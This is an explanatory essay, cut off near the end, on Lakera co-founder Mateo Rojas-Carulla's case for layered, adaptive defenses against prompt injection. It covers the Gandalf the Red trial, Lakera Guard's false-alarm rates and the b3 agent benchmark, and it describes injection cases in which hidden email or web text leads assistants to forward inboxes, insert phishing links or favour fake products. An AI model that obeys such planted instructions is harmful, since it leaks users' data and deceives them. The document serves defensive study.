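# Mateo Rojas-Carulla on defending LLM applications: layered and adaptive defenses

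## Why Rojas-Carulla thinks LLM applications need a different defense

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a large amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM application, such as a customer-service chatbot or an email summarizer, is software that sends input to such a model and uses its output. The developer steers the model mainly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's input. A prompt attack, often called prompt injection, is input that makes the model depart from the behavior the developer intended. The attacker either types that input into the application (a direct attack) or hides it in an email, web page or document that the model will read (an indirect attack).

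Mateo Rojas-Carulla, co-founder of the AI security company Lakera, argues that LLM applications need several layers of defense, that the layers must adapt to attackers, and that developers should account for how the layers burden legitimate users. Security engineers use the term "defense in depth" for combining different defenses so that one catches what another misses. One common layer is screening, which checks inputs or outputs with a separate filter or classifier, outside the model's own instructions. "Adaptive" has two senses in his work. In a 2025 paper he co-wrote, an adaptive defense takes account of a user's earlier requests in the same session. In his own essays, the term refers more loosely to any defense that learns from new attacks. He also writes a good deal about red-teaming, which is attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

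He came to the problem from machine learning. In a podcast interview, TestGuild's *AI and the New Era of Cybersecurity Threats with Mateo Rojas-Carulla* (2024), he said that he studied applied mathematics and computer science, planned to become a quantitative trader, and soon left a bank for a startup that built language models. His doctorate, from Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, was about how learning systems handle drastic changes in their input data. He did research at Meta's FAIR labs and worked as a software engineer at Google. He founded Lakera with David Haber and Matthias Kraft in 2021 (Check Point, 2025). Check Point, a security company, bought Lakera in the last quarter of 2025 for about $190 million in net cash (Check Point, 2026), and he now heads research on AI agent security there.

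So he has a financial and professional stake in the answer. Lakera's main product, Lakera Guard, screens a model's inputs and outputs, and an argument that older security tools cannot do this is also an argument for buying it. Some of his writing is plainly promotional. In *The Security Company of the Future Will Look Like OpenAI*, Rojas-Carulla (2025) warns readers against "buying another legacy vendor with an LLM wrapper." But people who do not sell his remedy also support his diagnosis of the weakness, and it should be considered separately.

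### Data that acts as code

In *Day Zero*, the opening essay of a series on automated red-teaming, Rojas-Carulla (2025) writes that models are vulnerable because they "don't strictly separate developer instructions from external inputs." An application gives the model one stretch of text containing the system prompt, the user's request and any outside material the task calls for. The model is useful because it acts on what that text means, so it may also follow a sentence in the outside material that reads like an instruction. Rojas-Carulla describes this as data becoming executable. An attacker who can put text where the model will read it needs no password or access to the system.

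Lakera built a small demonstration of this, which he described in the TestGuild interview: an assistant that read each incoming email and sent its owner a digest. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker sends the owner an ordinary-looking email that also contains instructions meant for the model.
2. The assistant fetches the email, because fetching email is its job, and passes the text to the model.
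3. The model treats the hidden instructions as part of its task.
4. The assistant can send mail as well as read it, so it forwards the contents of the inbox to the attacker, without asking the owner.

The owner never opened an attachment or clicked a link. Lakera had built the target itself, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but is little evidence of how often it succeeds. *Day Zero* describes two more attacks, both on real products. In the first, Lakera's staff red-teamed Google's Gemini workspace assistant with an email containing instructions in white text on a white background, and the assistant added a phishing link to its summary. In the second, which Rojas-Carulla takes from an academic paper, researchers put up a website for a nonexistent camera and hid instructions to the model in the page. Bing's search model often recommended the fake camera, sometimes above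 real ones.

Rojas-Carulla calls this attack surface entirely new, but the security writer Bruce Schneier sees an old problem in it. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), on his blog Schneier on Security, he traces many familiar flaws to the mixing of data with commands. One is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects plain data, such as a name. Both can be right, because the problem is old but needs a new fix. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the entry to the database separately, but nobody has an equivalent for a model that reads both as prose. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that, because the model has no inherent distinction between data and instruction, prompt attacks "may never be totally mitigated"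 in the way SQL injection can be.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the point a mathematical form. An LLM first turns every token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector. The developer's "should" and the attacker's "should" become the same vector, and nothing attached to it records who wrote it. Suppose now that someone tries to tell from a vector alone whether it came from the trusted side or the untrusted one, and that the two are equally likely. The lowest error rate any method can reach is

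½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two populations of vectors differ: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible method still errs once in a hundred times. The error disappears only when the overlap does, and two texts in the same language always share some words.

That argument holds for the raw input. Deeper in the network, each vector also carries information about its surroundings, which might separate the two populations. For those layers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. They add that finite training cannot certify a model against the unlimited ways to encode the same request. They conclude that perfect prevention is impossible inside a model of this design. They do not claim that all defenses are equally weak, and they exempt designs that enforce the separation by construction,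 such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or a policy engine outside the model that decides which tools may run.

Training can still narrow the gap. *LLMON* (2026) presents a markup language that labels the parts of a model's input, along with training that teaches the model to carry out only the instruction the markup points to. On a test with competing instructions, models with conventional training scored near zero, while models with the new training scored above 83%. That still leaves up to one case in six wrong on a fixed test, with no attacker searching for failures. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly judges that simpler versions of the idea, such as delimiters, role labels and written warnings, are good practice but create no "hard security boundary." Rojas-Carulla's word "strictly" holds up well, because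 models can learn to tell instructions from data only most of the time, and an attacker can exploit the cases where they fail.

### Almost anything in, almost anything out

Language models existed for years before this weakness mattered much. In the TestGuild interview, Rojas-Carulla attributes the change to two properties that arrived together with ChatGPT. The first, which he calls "universal interfaces", is that the model accepts nearly any input, including text in any language, images and audio, and can interpret things hidden inside it. The second, "universal capabilities", is that the model can do nearly anything with what it reads, even if the developer intended it for a narrow purpose.

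Rojas-Carulla contrasts LLMs with an automated trading system. The trading system may be extremely complex, but its builders know which market data go in and that only buy or sell orders can come out. They can limit each type of order without understanding how the system reaches its decisions. Nobody can list the possible inputs and outputs of an LLM in the same way.

The contrast is stronger for inputs than for outputs. A model can write almost any text, but it needs a tool to send email. In Lakera's demonstration, the damage depended on a tool that the developer had chosen to connect, and developers can choose to connect fewer tools. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, offers a rule of thumb. The danger is greatest when an application combines sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. It recommends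 limiting each of these and splitting up the work so that no sub-task has all three. The email assistant had all three, and it was also an agent, an application in which a model takes a series of actions with tools. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), which Rojas-Carulla co-wrote, uses "backbone LLM" for the language model that an agent calls at each step, and tests that model separately from the ordinary software around it.

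Universality also explains why he doesn't expect a patch without drawbacks. In *Day Zero* he argues that the weakness comes from the same flexibility that makes the models valuable, so repairs tend to make them less useful. A filter strict enough to stop every odd-looking request would also block customers who write in a second language or paste in code, and counting only the attacks it stops would miss those errors.

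Because of these two properties, he thinks a chatbot for employees can be a bigger worry than one for the public. This surprises many companies, which usually assume that outsiders will abuse a public chatbot and that staff have no reason to abuse their own. But an internal chatbot typically searches company documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Some of those documents came from outside, by email or download. If one contains an indirect attack, an employee who asks an innocent question may get back a phishing link or false information from a tool that the employer provided and the employee has every reason to trust.

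This is a sound account of what can happen, but in the interview he gave no figures on whether it happens more often than attacks on public chatbots. Later evidence gives him some support. Salivio (2026), in *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks*, reports Rojas-Carulla's summary of a 30-day sample of attacks that Lakera collected in late 2025, from systems that Lakera Guard protects and from one of the company's games. Indirect attacks needed fewer attempts than direct ones. Salivio does not say how many fewer, and the sample came from Lakera, which sells the protection.

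### The argument from AI history

Because engineers cannot patch this weakness out of the model, they need a way to catch attacks on the way in. Rojas-Carulla (2025) approaches this problem through the history of AI in *What the AI Past Teaches Us About the Future of AI Security*. He recalls that engineers once tried to recognize cats with hand-written rules about ears, tails and the distribution of pixels. The rules failed when a cat was in the dark, at an angle or in a Halloween costume, and every added exception left others uncovered. Language researchers had the same problem with grammars and dictionaries. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin using features it had learned from examples, and learned systems later became dominant in language processing too.

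Rojas-Carulla thinks AI security is stuck where computer vision was before 2012. Companies rely on pattern matching, prompt filters, fixed guardrails and manual test cases. He grants that these are "fine for covering the basics," but attackers rephrase their attacks and the filters do not generalize. He thinks defenders should train models to recognize attacks even in forms not in their training data, and keep training them as tactics change.

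The analogy is imperfect because nobody chose the ImageNet photographs to defeat AlexNet. The contest measured average accuracy on pictures drawn from much the same source as the training pictures, whereas an attacker may need only one success. If a detector catches 99% of attacks and an attacker sends 100 different ones, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one will get through about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual odds can be higher or lower. An attacker who sees which attempts fail can adjust the next one, but a defender who notices a run of failures can block the attacker.

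The history of computer vision after 2012 also complicates his argument. Within two years of AlexNet, researchers found that tiny, deliberately computed changes to a picture could make such networks misclassify it. Language models have a similar flaw. Pant and colleagues cite work in which adding strings of irrelevant tokens to a harmful request made several models comply instead of refusing.

An adversary therefore strengthens Rojas-Carulla's case against fixed rules but weakens his case for learned detectors. If fixed rules could not cope with cats, they will do worse against people trying to evade them. But the success of learning in vision does not show that a learned detector will hold against someone who is probing it. Rojas-Carulla had recognized this three months earlier in *Day Zero*, where he compared the task to building a self-driving car that must also survive deliberate attempts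 to make it fail. That analogy is much better, though much less encouraging. In the June essay, he describes attackers who reword whatever a filter blocks, but he never mentions that image recognition had no such opponent.

It also reduces defense to a choice between rule-based and learned detection. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists detection among several attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. The agency suggests that developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted helper that an outsider can persuade to misuse its authority, and design the system accordingly. On this view, a better detector is worth having, but the system should still be safe when the detector fails.

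### His caveats

Rojas-Carulla raised part of this objection himself. He told TestGuild that naively using one LLM to secure another creates a "single point of failure," because the attack that fools the application's model can fool the guard too. The guard has to read the hostile text to judge it, which exposes it to the attack. The AI Now Institute has described such a case, in which AI agents that users had set to check outside material for security risks were vulnerable to prompt attacks in that material. Rojas-Carulla's answer is that designers must build the guard to recognize threats while resisting them, but he did not explain how in the interview. The theorem gives a reason for caution, because its limits also apply to a separate detector's verdicts if that detector is a language model of the same design.

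He is firmer about ordinary access control. Near the end of the interview he advised developers to ask what the model needs access to and to make sure that only the right users can reach the right data, whatever screening they add. *Day Zero* likewise says that the traditional security playbook still applies. That is hard to reconcile with his essay two months later on the security company of the future, which calls for abandoning the old assumptions and "starting fresh." The practical advice is the better guide to his position. His company, Lakera, repeated it in early 2026, when *OpenClaw shows what happens when AI agents act on human authority* recommended least privilege, the old rule that each program should have only the permissions its task requires.

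Under this rule, the email assistant could read and summarize messages but not send any. It then couldn't mail the inbox to an attacker, even if a hidden instruction completely fooled the model. It could still put a phishing link in the summary, as Gemini did, because it must be free to write the summary.

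## How the layers performed against real attackers, and what they cost users

Taking away a tool limits the damage once an attack on the model has succeeded. Rojas-Carulla's main evidence on how often the other layers prevent attacks from succeeding comes from a game.

Gandalf is a public website where players try to make a language model reveal a password. It grew out of an internal hackathon at Lakera, in which one team defended a model that held a password and another attacked it. The original version went online in May 2023 with seven levels, and Lakera reported that 8% of users got past the seventh. By early 2025, more than a million people had sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses. Players did not need to be hackers, and Rojas-Carulla told TestGuild about ten- and eleven-year-olds who could beat every level.

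Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) turned the game into an experiment in *Gandalf the Red*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main peer-reviewed venues. All 26 authors list Lakera as their affiliation, and Rojas-Carulla is listed last, the usual place for a senior researcher. They argue that earlier tests can make a defense look stronger than it is, because published collections of attacks are fixed and model providers already block many of the attacks in them. Gandalf's players see each refusal and try something else. An attack succeeds if it reveals the password, whereas many other tests only check whether a prompt looked malicious.

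### The randomized trial

From October 1 to November 7, 2024, Lakera ran a modified version of the game. It randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and to one of three applications: a general chatbot, a text summarizer, or a chatbot meant to discuss only wizards. Lakera collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in 36,286 sessions, where a session is one player's attempts at one level. It has published the dataset.

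Players started with an undefended tutorial and then met five defenses:

- **Weak prompt.** A short addition to the system prompt forbids the unwanted behavior. In the general chatbot it is one sentence telling the model not to reveal the password.
- **Substring check.** Ordinary code searches for particular strings. In the general chatbot it blocks any request containing "password" or "secret", and any response containing the password itself.
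- **LLM checker.** A second call to the same model reads the request and the response and judges whether the player has extracted the password.
- **Strong prompt.** A much longer system prompt describes what the model may and may not do, with examples.
- **Combined.** The strong prompt, the substring check and the LLM checker run together, and any one of them can block.

The weak prompt always came first and the combined level last. The three defenses in between came in random order, so that players' growing experience would not favor any of them. The substring check and LLM checker levels also included the weak prompt.

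### Putting security and usability in one formula

To weigh the attacks a defense stops against its burden on legitimate users, Pfister and colleagues propose a framework called the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model (D-SEC), which measures attackers and legitimate users separately, over whole sessions. The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attacker sessions that end without a successful exploit. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of legitimate sessions in which the defense blocks nothing. The developer's overall score for a defense is

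V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

where Q is security, R is usability, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much usability matters. The trial used AFR for Q and SCR for R.

In an invented example, defense X has an AFR of 0.90 and an SCR of 0.70, while the less strict defense Y has 0.75 and 0.95. A developer who cares mostly about security might set λ at 0.3. X then scores 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.84, and Y scores 0.81. At λ = 0.7, Y scores higher, with 0.89 to X's 0.76. The two tie at λ = 0.375.

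The formula makes the choice explicit, but developers still have to choose λ themselves, and a bank and a recipe site would reasonably pick different values. The formula also treats all exploits as equally bad. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting attacks by severity in practice.

Everyone who plays Gandalf is an attacker, so the legitimate requests had to come from elsewhere. The researchers drew 1,000 ordinary requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations and wrote 60 borderline ones, innocent questions likely to set off a defense, such as a request for good ways to protect a password. They sent all of these to the general chatbot. The results for GPT-4 were:

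| Defense | AFR | Ordinary requests wrongly blocked | Borderline requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prompt | 0.20 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Substring check | 0.43 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| LLM checker | 0.39 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Strong prompt | 0.93 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Combined | 0.78 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The two right-hand columns show why Pfister and colleagues want developers to test defenses with their own users' requests. An IT help desk gets questions about passwords all day, so a defense that looks harmless on general conversation could be intolerable there. The estimates are rough because there were only 60 borderline requests. The 95% confidence interval for the 26.3% figure is about 16% to 40%.

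The researchers warn against reading the AFR column as a ranking. They put more work into the strong prompt than into the LLM checker, and they know of no easy way to make two different kinds of defense equally strict. The combined level, in the bottom row, also faced different attackers. It contains the strong prompt, yet its AFR is lower because only players who had already beaten the strong prompt could attempt it.

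The LLM checker performed poorly, with an AFR of just 0.15 for GPT-3.5 in the general chatbot. Pfister and colleagues give two reasons for this. The checker was the same model as the one it guarded, so the same attacks tended to work on both, which is the "single point of failure" Rojas-Carulla described to TestGuild. The checker also did badly against attacks unlike the examples in its instructions.

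### What a stronger system prompt costs

In the table, the strong prompt raised GPT-4's AFR from 0.20 to 0.93 while wrongly refusing only two in a thousand ordinary requests. That figure may understate the effect on users, because SCR counts only refusals, and a system prompt can also change answers without refusing.

The researchers compared each defended model's answers with those of the undefended one. Under the strong prompt, GPT-4's median answer was about 15% shorter, and the content had also shifted, by a standard measure of text similarity. The weak prompt had the same effects to a smaller degree. A developer who counted only refusals would have missed these changes. The changes suggest worse answers but don't prove it, because a shorter answer can be just as good and no human readers judged the quality.

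As a side effect, the passwords, which were ordinary words, sometimes turned up in answers to unrelated questions. When the password was IMPECCABLE, the model answered a question about a band's live shows by praising the band's "impeccable musicianship". With GPT-4 and the strong prompt, the password appeared in 5% of answers to legitimate requests, though some of those cases may be coincidence.

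It is fair to infer from these results that hardening the system prompt is not enough by itself, since some attackers beat the strong prompt with every model in every application, and it failed in 42% of sessions with GPT-3.5 in the wizard chatbot. Rojas-Carulla does not make this claim in his comments on the paper. His June 2025 essay criticizes prompt filters and static guardrails without mentioning system prompts, and in Lakera's *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a company article about the paper, he recommends using the system prompt to state an application's purpose. His closest remark there is that Gandalf's defenses in general often stop an attacker's first attempt, "but eventually they all fall." In this trial, however, nobody beat the combined level of the general chatbot when it ran on GPT-4o-mini, though few players got far enough to try.

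### Why combining defenses helps, and when it doesn't

Defense in depth works only if the layers fail on different attacks. Players faced one defense at a time, so the game alone could not show whether the layers did. Pfister and colleagues therefore took the last prompt from each session at the three middle levels, removed duplicates, and sent each remaining prompt to all three defenses. They left out the summarizer, because its refusals are hard to detect automatically, and discarded attacks that the weak prompt could stop.

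At least one of the three defenses caught 87% of the remaining attacks, but only 14.5% were caught by all three. So most attacks that got past one defense would have been caught by another, which is the best evidence in the paper for Rojas-Carulla's first recommendation.

The same arithmetic applies to legitimate users, since the layers also make different mistakes. If any single flag is enough to block, 62% of the borderline requests get through. If all three defenses must agree, 99% do, but the combination then stops only about 15% of attacks. Between these extremes lie other rules, such as ignoring one defense unless another agrees with it. With three defenses there are 256 possible rules, few enough for a computer to try them all, and the best one depends on λ:

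| λ | V if any flag blocks | V if all three must agree | V of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

When security carries most of the weight, no rule beats the strictest one. At λ = 0.75, the best rule lets through requests flagged only by the substring check, which makes sense given how many innocent requests that check blocks. The researchers appear to have used the same data to choose each rule and to score it, so part of its advantage may be luck. Q here covers only single attacks, so it doesn't account for attackers who try again.

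Players in the game could retry without limit, yet only 2.9% of those who reached the combined level beat it in the general chatbot, 6.3% in the summarizer and 6.4% in the wizard chatbot. These percentages may overstate the defense's strength, because the AFR of 0.78 for GPT-4 in the general chatbot implies that attackers succeeded in 22% of sessions at that level. The 2.9% and 22% figures would agree if most players who reached the level never sent it a prompt, but Pfister and colleagues do not explain the difference.

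### Narrower applications

Rojas-Carulla's advice to state an application's purpose rests on a comparison of the three applications. The average number of levels that a player solved was:

| Application | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Summarizer | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| Wizard chatbot | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |

Players got less far in both narrow applications, whichever model they faced. In the summarizer they had an extra obstacle, because they first had to get the model to follow their text as an instruction instead of condensing it.

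The combined level seemed easier to beat in the narrow applications, where pass rates were more than twice as high. Much of this difference comes from which players reached that level. In the general chatbot, 24.4% of all players cleared the three middle levels. Only 6.3% did in the summarizer, and they were presumably the most skilled or stubborn. Of everyone who started, 0.7% beat the combined level in the general chatbot and 0.4% did in the summarizer, so the summarizer was harder to beat overall, as expected.

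In the wizard chatbot, though, 1.0% of all players beat the combined level, still more than in the general chatbot, so selection does not explain this difference. With roughly 5,000 players per application, each percentage represents a few dozen people, so chance could explain the gap. The paper's appendix also lists the wizard version of the combined level without its LLM checker. This is probably a misprint, but if it is accurate, the level was easier.

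The researchers sent the legitimate requests only to the general chatbot, so the effect of narrowing a chatbot's scope on legitimate users is unknown. It could be large, since the wizard chatbot's substring check blocked every message that did not contain the word "wizard" and would have rejected a legitimate question about Merlin that didn't use the word.

### Ending the session

The defenses described so far judge each request without considering the user's earlier ones, but attackers who eventually succeed usually fail many times first. In the general chatbot, players who beat the strong prompt needed about 28 to 35 prompts on average, depending on the model. An adaptive defense, as the paper defines it, uses that history. The paper's version is very simple. It counts how many of a user's requests the other defenses have flagged and ends the session when the count reaches a threshold.

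Pfister and colleagues tested the rule on the hardest cases, successful sessions whose final prompt had got past all three defenses. They reran every earlier, failed prompt from those sessions through the defenses and counted the flags. With the combined defense and a threshold of three, the rule would have ended 75% of the sessions before the final prompt.

A threshold above one flag spares most legitimate users from losing their session because they seldom trigger several false alarms. Suppose a defense wrongly flags 2% of innocent requests, about the rate for the combined defense with GPT-4 on ordinary requests, and a user sends ten requests with independent chances of a false alarm. The probability that the user sees at least one refusal is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With a threshold of three flags, the probability of losing the session is under 0.1%.

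That calculation depends heavily on the 2%. At the 26.3% rate for borderline requests, about half of such users would reach three flags. The calculation also assumes that requests are independent, which is generous because someone whose job involves passwords will keep asking about them. The paper's own usability estimates make the same assumption and use attackers' session lengths, because the researchers had no real multi-request sessions from legitimate users. In these estimates, SCR counts a session as complete if it stays below the threshold, even if the user was refused once or twice.

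For borderline users and λ = 0.4, the best threshold was two. Lakera says in its article on the paper that a threshold of four significantly improves security without a large effect on usability.

The 75% figure also comes from replaying games in which no player faced a threshold. Players who knew about one would have been more careful with their early attempts, or would have opened a new session after two flags. An application can counter new sessions by tying the flag count to an account, a payment card or an employee's login, which works better where new identities are hard to get. A threshold offers much less protection against an indirect attack, because the flags would accumulate against the user who opened the poisoned document, while the attacker could test the attack elsewhere and send only the finished version.

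### Beyond passwords and 2024 models

The trial tested almost only direct attacks, typed by people who wanted a password. The summarizer imitated an indirect attack by treating the player's text as a document, but players could read each summary and revise their text, which someone who hides instructions in an email often cannot do. No application had tools, so the trial did not test anything like the assistant that forwarded an inbox. Rojas-Carulla and other co-authors later studied agents with the b3 benchmark. Pfister and colleagues call for broader tests before drawing conclusions about applications in general.

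The models are also old. The researchers partially checked GPT-4o by resending prompts that players had written for the other models. With the strong prompt, it wrongly refused none of the borderline requests, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4 and 11.9% for GPT-4o-mini, though its median answer was still about 11% shorter than without a defense. This suggests that better models can reduce the harm a strict system prompt does to usability. The check provides little evidence about security, because nobody was adapting the attacks to GPT-4o.

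A later contest gives some independent support for layering. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day competition that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025, with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, and nearly everyone could get around simple guardrails. Defenses with several steps held up many players, but about 34% still solved the final scenario. Some of the drop from 98% must be due to people running out of time or interest. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organization OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

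## Lakera Guard and continuous red-teaming

Gandalf also led Lakera to its main product, Guard. Rojas-Carulla told TestGuild that companies saw the game and asked for the protections behind it. Lakera turned them down because Gandalf was only a game, but it took the requests as a sign that large companies were eager to build with LLMs and that security was holding them back. He thought their most pressing need was real-time screening, and Lakera built Guard to provide it.

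Lakera published a test score for Guard dated June 12, 2024, almost four months before the randomized trial in *Gandalf the Red* began. The trial therefore cannot have shaped Guard's first design, though the attacks that Gandalf's players had been sending since May 2023 could have.

### One request through Guard

Check Point now sells Guard under the name AI Guardrails. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a refund. According to Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint*, a page of documentation for developers, the request goes like this:

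1. The application can send the customer's message to Guard before the model reads it. This check is optional.
2. The model reads the message and writes an answer.
3. Before showing the answer, the application sends the conversation to Guard's single API endpoint, the address where Guard accepts requests from other software. It labels each part as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool.
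4. Detectors look for prompt attacks in the message, and for problems such as leaked personal data, offensive content or suspicious links in the answer.
5. Guard compares each detector's confidence with a threshold in the company's policy, and reports whether anything exceeded it.
6. The application decides what to do, such as blocking the answer, warning the user or alerting the security team.

Lakera recommends checking after the model answers because this adds little delay and still happens before anyone sees the result. But an agent might already have sent an email before a final check, so Lakera tells developers to call Guard at every step and every tool call.

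The labels in step 3 address the weakness Rojas-Carulla diagnosed, because the application can track where each piece of text came from even when the model can't distinguish the sources. Guard screens tool results as untrusted but does not screen the system prompt, which it treats as trusted. If a developer mistakenly puts the application's own instructions in the user's message, Guard is likely to flag them, because they look just like an attack.

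The single endpoint and central policy reflect his point in the interview that one security team may have to protect hundreds of product teams, each using a different model. The thresholds reflect his concern for legitimate users. Lakera's *Policies* lists four levels, from L1 ("lenient"), with very few false alarms, to L4 ("paranoid"), with very few missed attacks. Picking a level is the same choice as picking λ in the D-SEC formula. Lakera suggests first running Guard in a mode that only logs detections, then blocking at L1 and raising the level gradually. A simulator shows how much of a company's past traffic each level would have flagged, but someone still has to work out which flags were mistakes.

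Screening an answer before it is complete can also cause false alarms. Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so an application may screen unfinished sentences. In Lakera's example, Guard flags "I like to kill", then clears the sentence once it continues with "time by playing video games". Waiting for the whole sentence avoids the mistake but delays the answer for the user.

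Guard is adaptive in the loose sense of Rojas-Carulla's essays, since Lakera says it updates the detectors daily to cover new attacks. Guard uses earlier messages as context but screens only the latest exchange. Lakera's *Metadata* explains how an application can attach user and session IDs to each request, which help staff find suspicious users in the logs. It doesn't describe any automatic rule for ending a session, such as the paper's rule of ending one after several flags. A developer who wants the paper's threshold can count the flags in the application.

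Check Point's version does more for agents. Lakera lists an early-access product that finds a company's agents, records which tools they can use and rates their risks. According to Lakera's *Introduction to AI Agent Security*, a policy can also include a list of permitted tools and a detector for actions outside an agent's mandate. Restricting tools this way is close to Rojas-Carulla's advice on access control.

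In the interview, Rojas-Carulla called Guard "our AI firewall product", although he later urged security companies to abandon old assumptions. The name suits Guard's position, since a firewall also stands between a system and the outside world and applies a central policy. Lakera even matches Guard's four levels to the "paranoia levels" that OWASP defines for web application firewalls. Rojas-Carulla rejects relying on fixed rules to recognize attacks, and Guard's main detectors are trained models. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a trained detector estimates whether a text is an attack and is sometimes wrong, whereas a firewall that closes a network port closes it to everyone.

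### How often Guard is wrong

Lakera measures Guard with its own Prompt Injection Test (PINT), which it describes as 3,007 English inputs that include public and proprietary attacks, harmless text chosen to trigger false alarms, and long documents. Guard scored 98.1% in the June 2024 test, and an undated Lakera marketing page gives 97.7%. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) cite a lower score from Lakera, 92.5%, and take it to mean that Guard misclassified about 7.5% of the inputs. They give no test date, and either Guard or the test may have changed between scores.

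Lakera calls PINT neutral because its inputs are not a known public dataset that vendors could tune their products to. But Lakera chose the inputs and sells one of the products being compared. As Rojas-Carulla's own work makes clear, a single score also does not show whether the errors were missed attacks or false alarms.

Outside researchers have measured these separately. *InjecGuard* (2024) tested Guard and five other detectors on attacks, ordinary text, and innocent prompts containing words typical of attacks. None was highly accurate on all three. A detector can easily do well on innocent prompts and still miss most attacks. Wu and Maslowski found that Phi-4-mini, a small open model, correctly passed 99% of the innocent prompts with suspicious words, a better result than Guard's in the earlier study, but caught only 17% of a sample of email attacks.

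*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a more recent test and the most informative one, compared 33 screening systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a vendor. On two public collections of prompt injections, Guard caught 95.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.4% of innocent prompts. PIGuard, a rival detector, caught 92.1% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. If those rates held for an application that received 100,000 requests, 100 of them attacks, Guard would catch about 96 attacks and flag about 14,400 innocent requests, while PIGuard would catch about 92 and flag about 300. Few companies would accept that many more false alarms to stop four more attacks.

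Guard did much worse on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce harmful content. It caught 95.3% of them but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, the highest rate among the dedicated detectors. Many of those harmless prompts were written in the style of a jailbreak, and Waibl and colleagues counted flagging them as an error. Lakera could reasonably reply that Guard is supposed to detect attempted manipulation, whatever the attacker asks for. Ordinary customers also rarely write like that, so the 81.9% is a poor guide to how often Guard would interrupt them.

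Guard's settings probably matter too. Waibl and colleagues list Guard as "default" in their results, and Lakera's default policy runs every detector at L4. If they used that policy, some of the false alarms may have come from detectors for personal data or unfamiliar links rather than prompt attacks. Lakera warns that the default is too strict for production, and says customers who calibrate Guard at production scale typically see false alarm rates below 0.5%. It doesn't say how many attacks Guard misses at that setting, which a buyer would also need to know.

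A detector that rarely flags harmless text in one application may do so more often in another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often detectors flag harmless tool results, the material an agent reads as it works, and found rates from 0% to over 90%. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool results in one set of agent tasks. Because a task usually involves several results, those errors would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. A company that has calibrated Guard on a chatbot should measure its false-positive rate again before using it with an agent.

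### From crowds to an automated attacker

A detector that learns from attacks needs a supply of new ones. In *Day Zero*, Rojas-Carulla calls human crowds the "gold standard" for finding them and gives Gandalf as an example. A crowd tries things that a small team of experts would not think of. But people are expensive and slow, and a company can't assemble thousands of them every time it changes a model or connects a new tool.

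In March 2025, Rojas-Carulla announced a plan to build an automated red teamer that would be better than any human at attacking AI applications. He argued that only AI could generate attacks of the necessary quality and spot them in data. He also planned to develop and publicly release a benchmark for measuring how good a red teamer is.

Lakera has delivered part of this. The front page of its documentation, *Assess, monitor, protect and control your AI agents*, lists a product called AI Red Teaming, which developers can have scan an application automatically whenever they change the code. This is continuous red-teaming in a practical sense, but scanning automatically does not by itself make the product better than human attackers. Lakera also released a public benchmark, b3, in October 2025, but b3 measures how well models resist attacks, whereas the promised benchmark was meant to measure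 the attackers.

Rojas-Carulla and his six co-authors, two of them from the UK AI Security Institute, are also cautious about automation in the b3 paper, *Breaking Agent Backbones*. They write that no openly available method generates strong attacks and that manual red-teaming is still the gold standard, and they again crowdsourced their attacks.

### The b3 benchmark

Testing a whole agent is laborious because someone has to simulate its tools, its documents and every step it might take. The b3 benchmark avoids this by using threat snapshots, each of which reconstructs a single call to the agent's backbone LLM at a dangerous moment. One call is enough because the LLM has no memory between calls, so the agent must send it everything it needs each time. A threat snapshot contains the full text the model would receive, the place where the attacker can insert something, and a way to score the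 result.

There are ten imaginary applications. In one, a travel planner reads a website that contains an attack, and the attacker wants a phishing link in the itinerary. In another, a legal assistant retrieves a poisoned court filing, and the attacker wants it to email protected witness information to an outsider. Each application comes in three versions:

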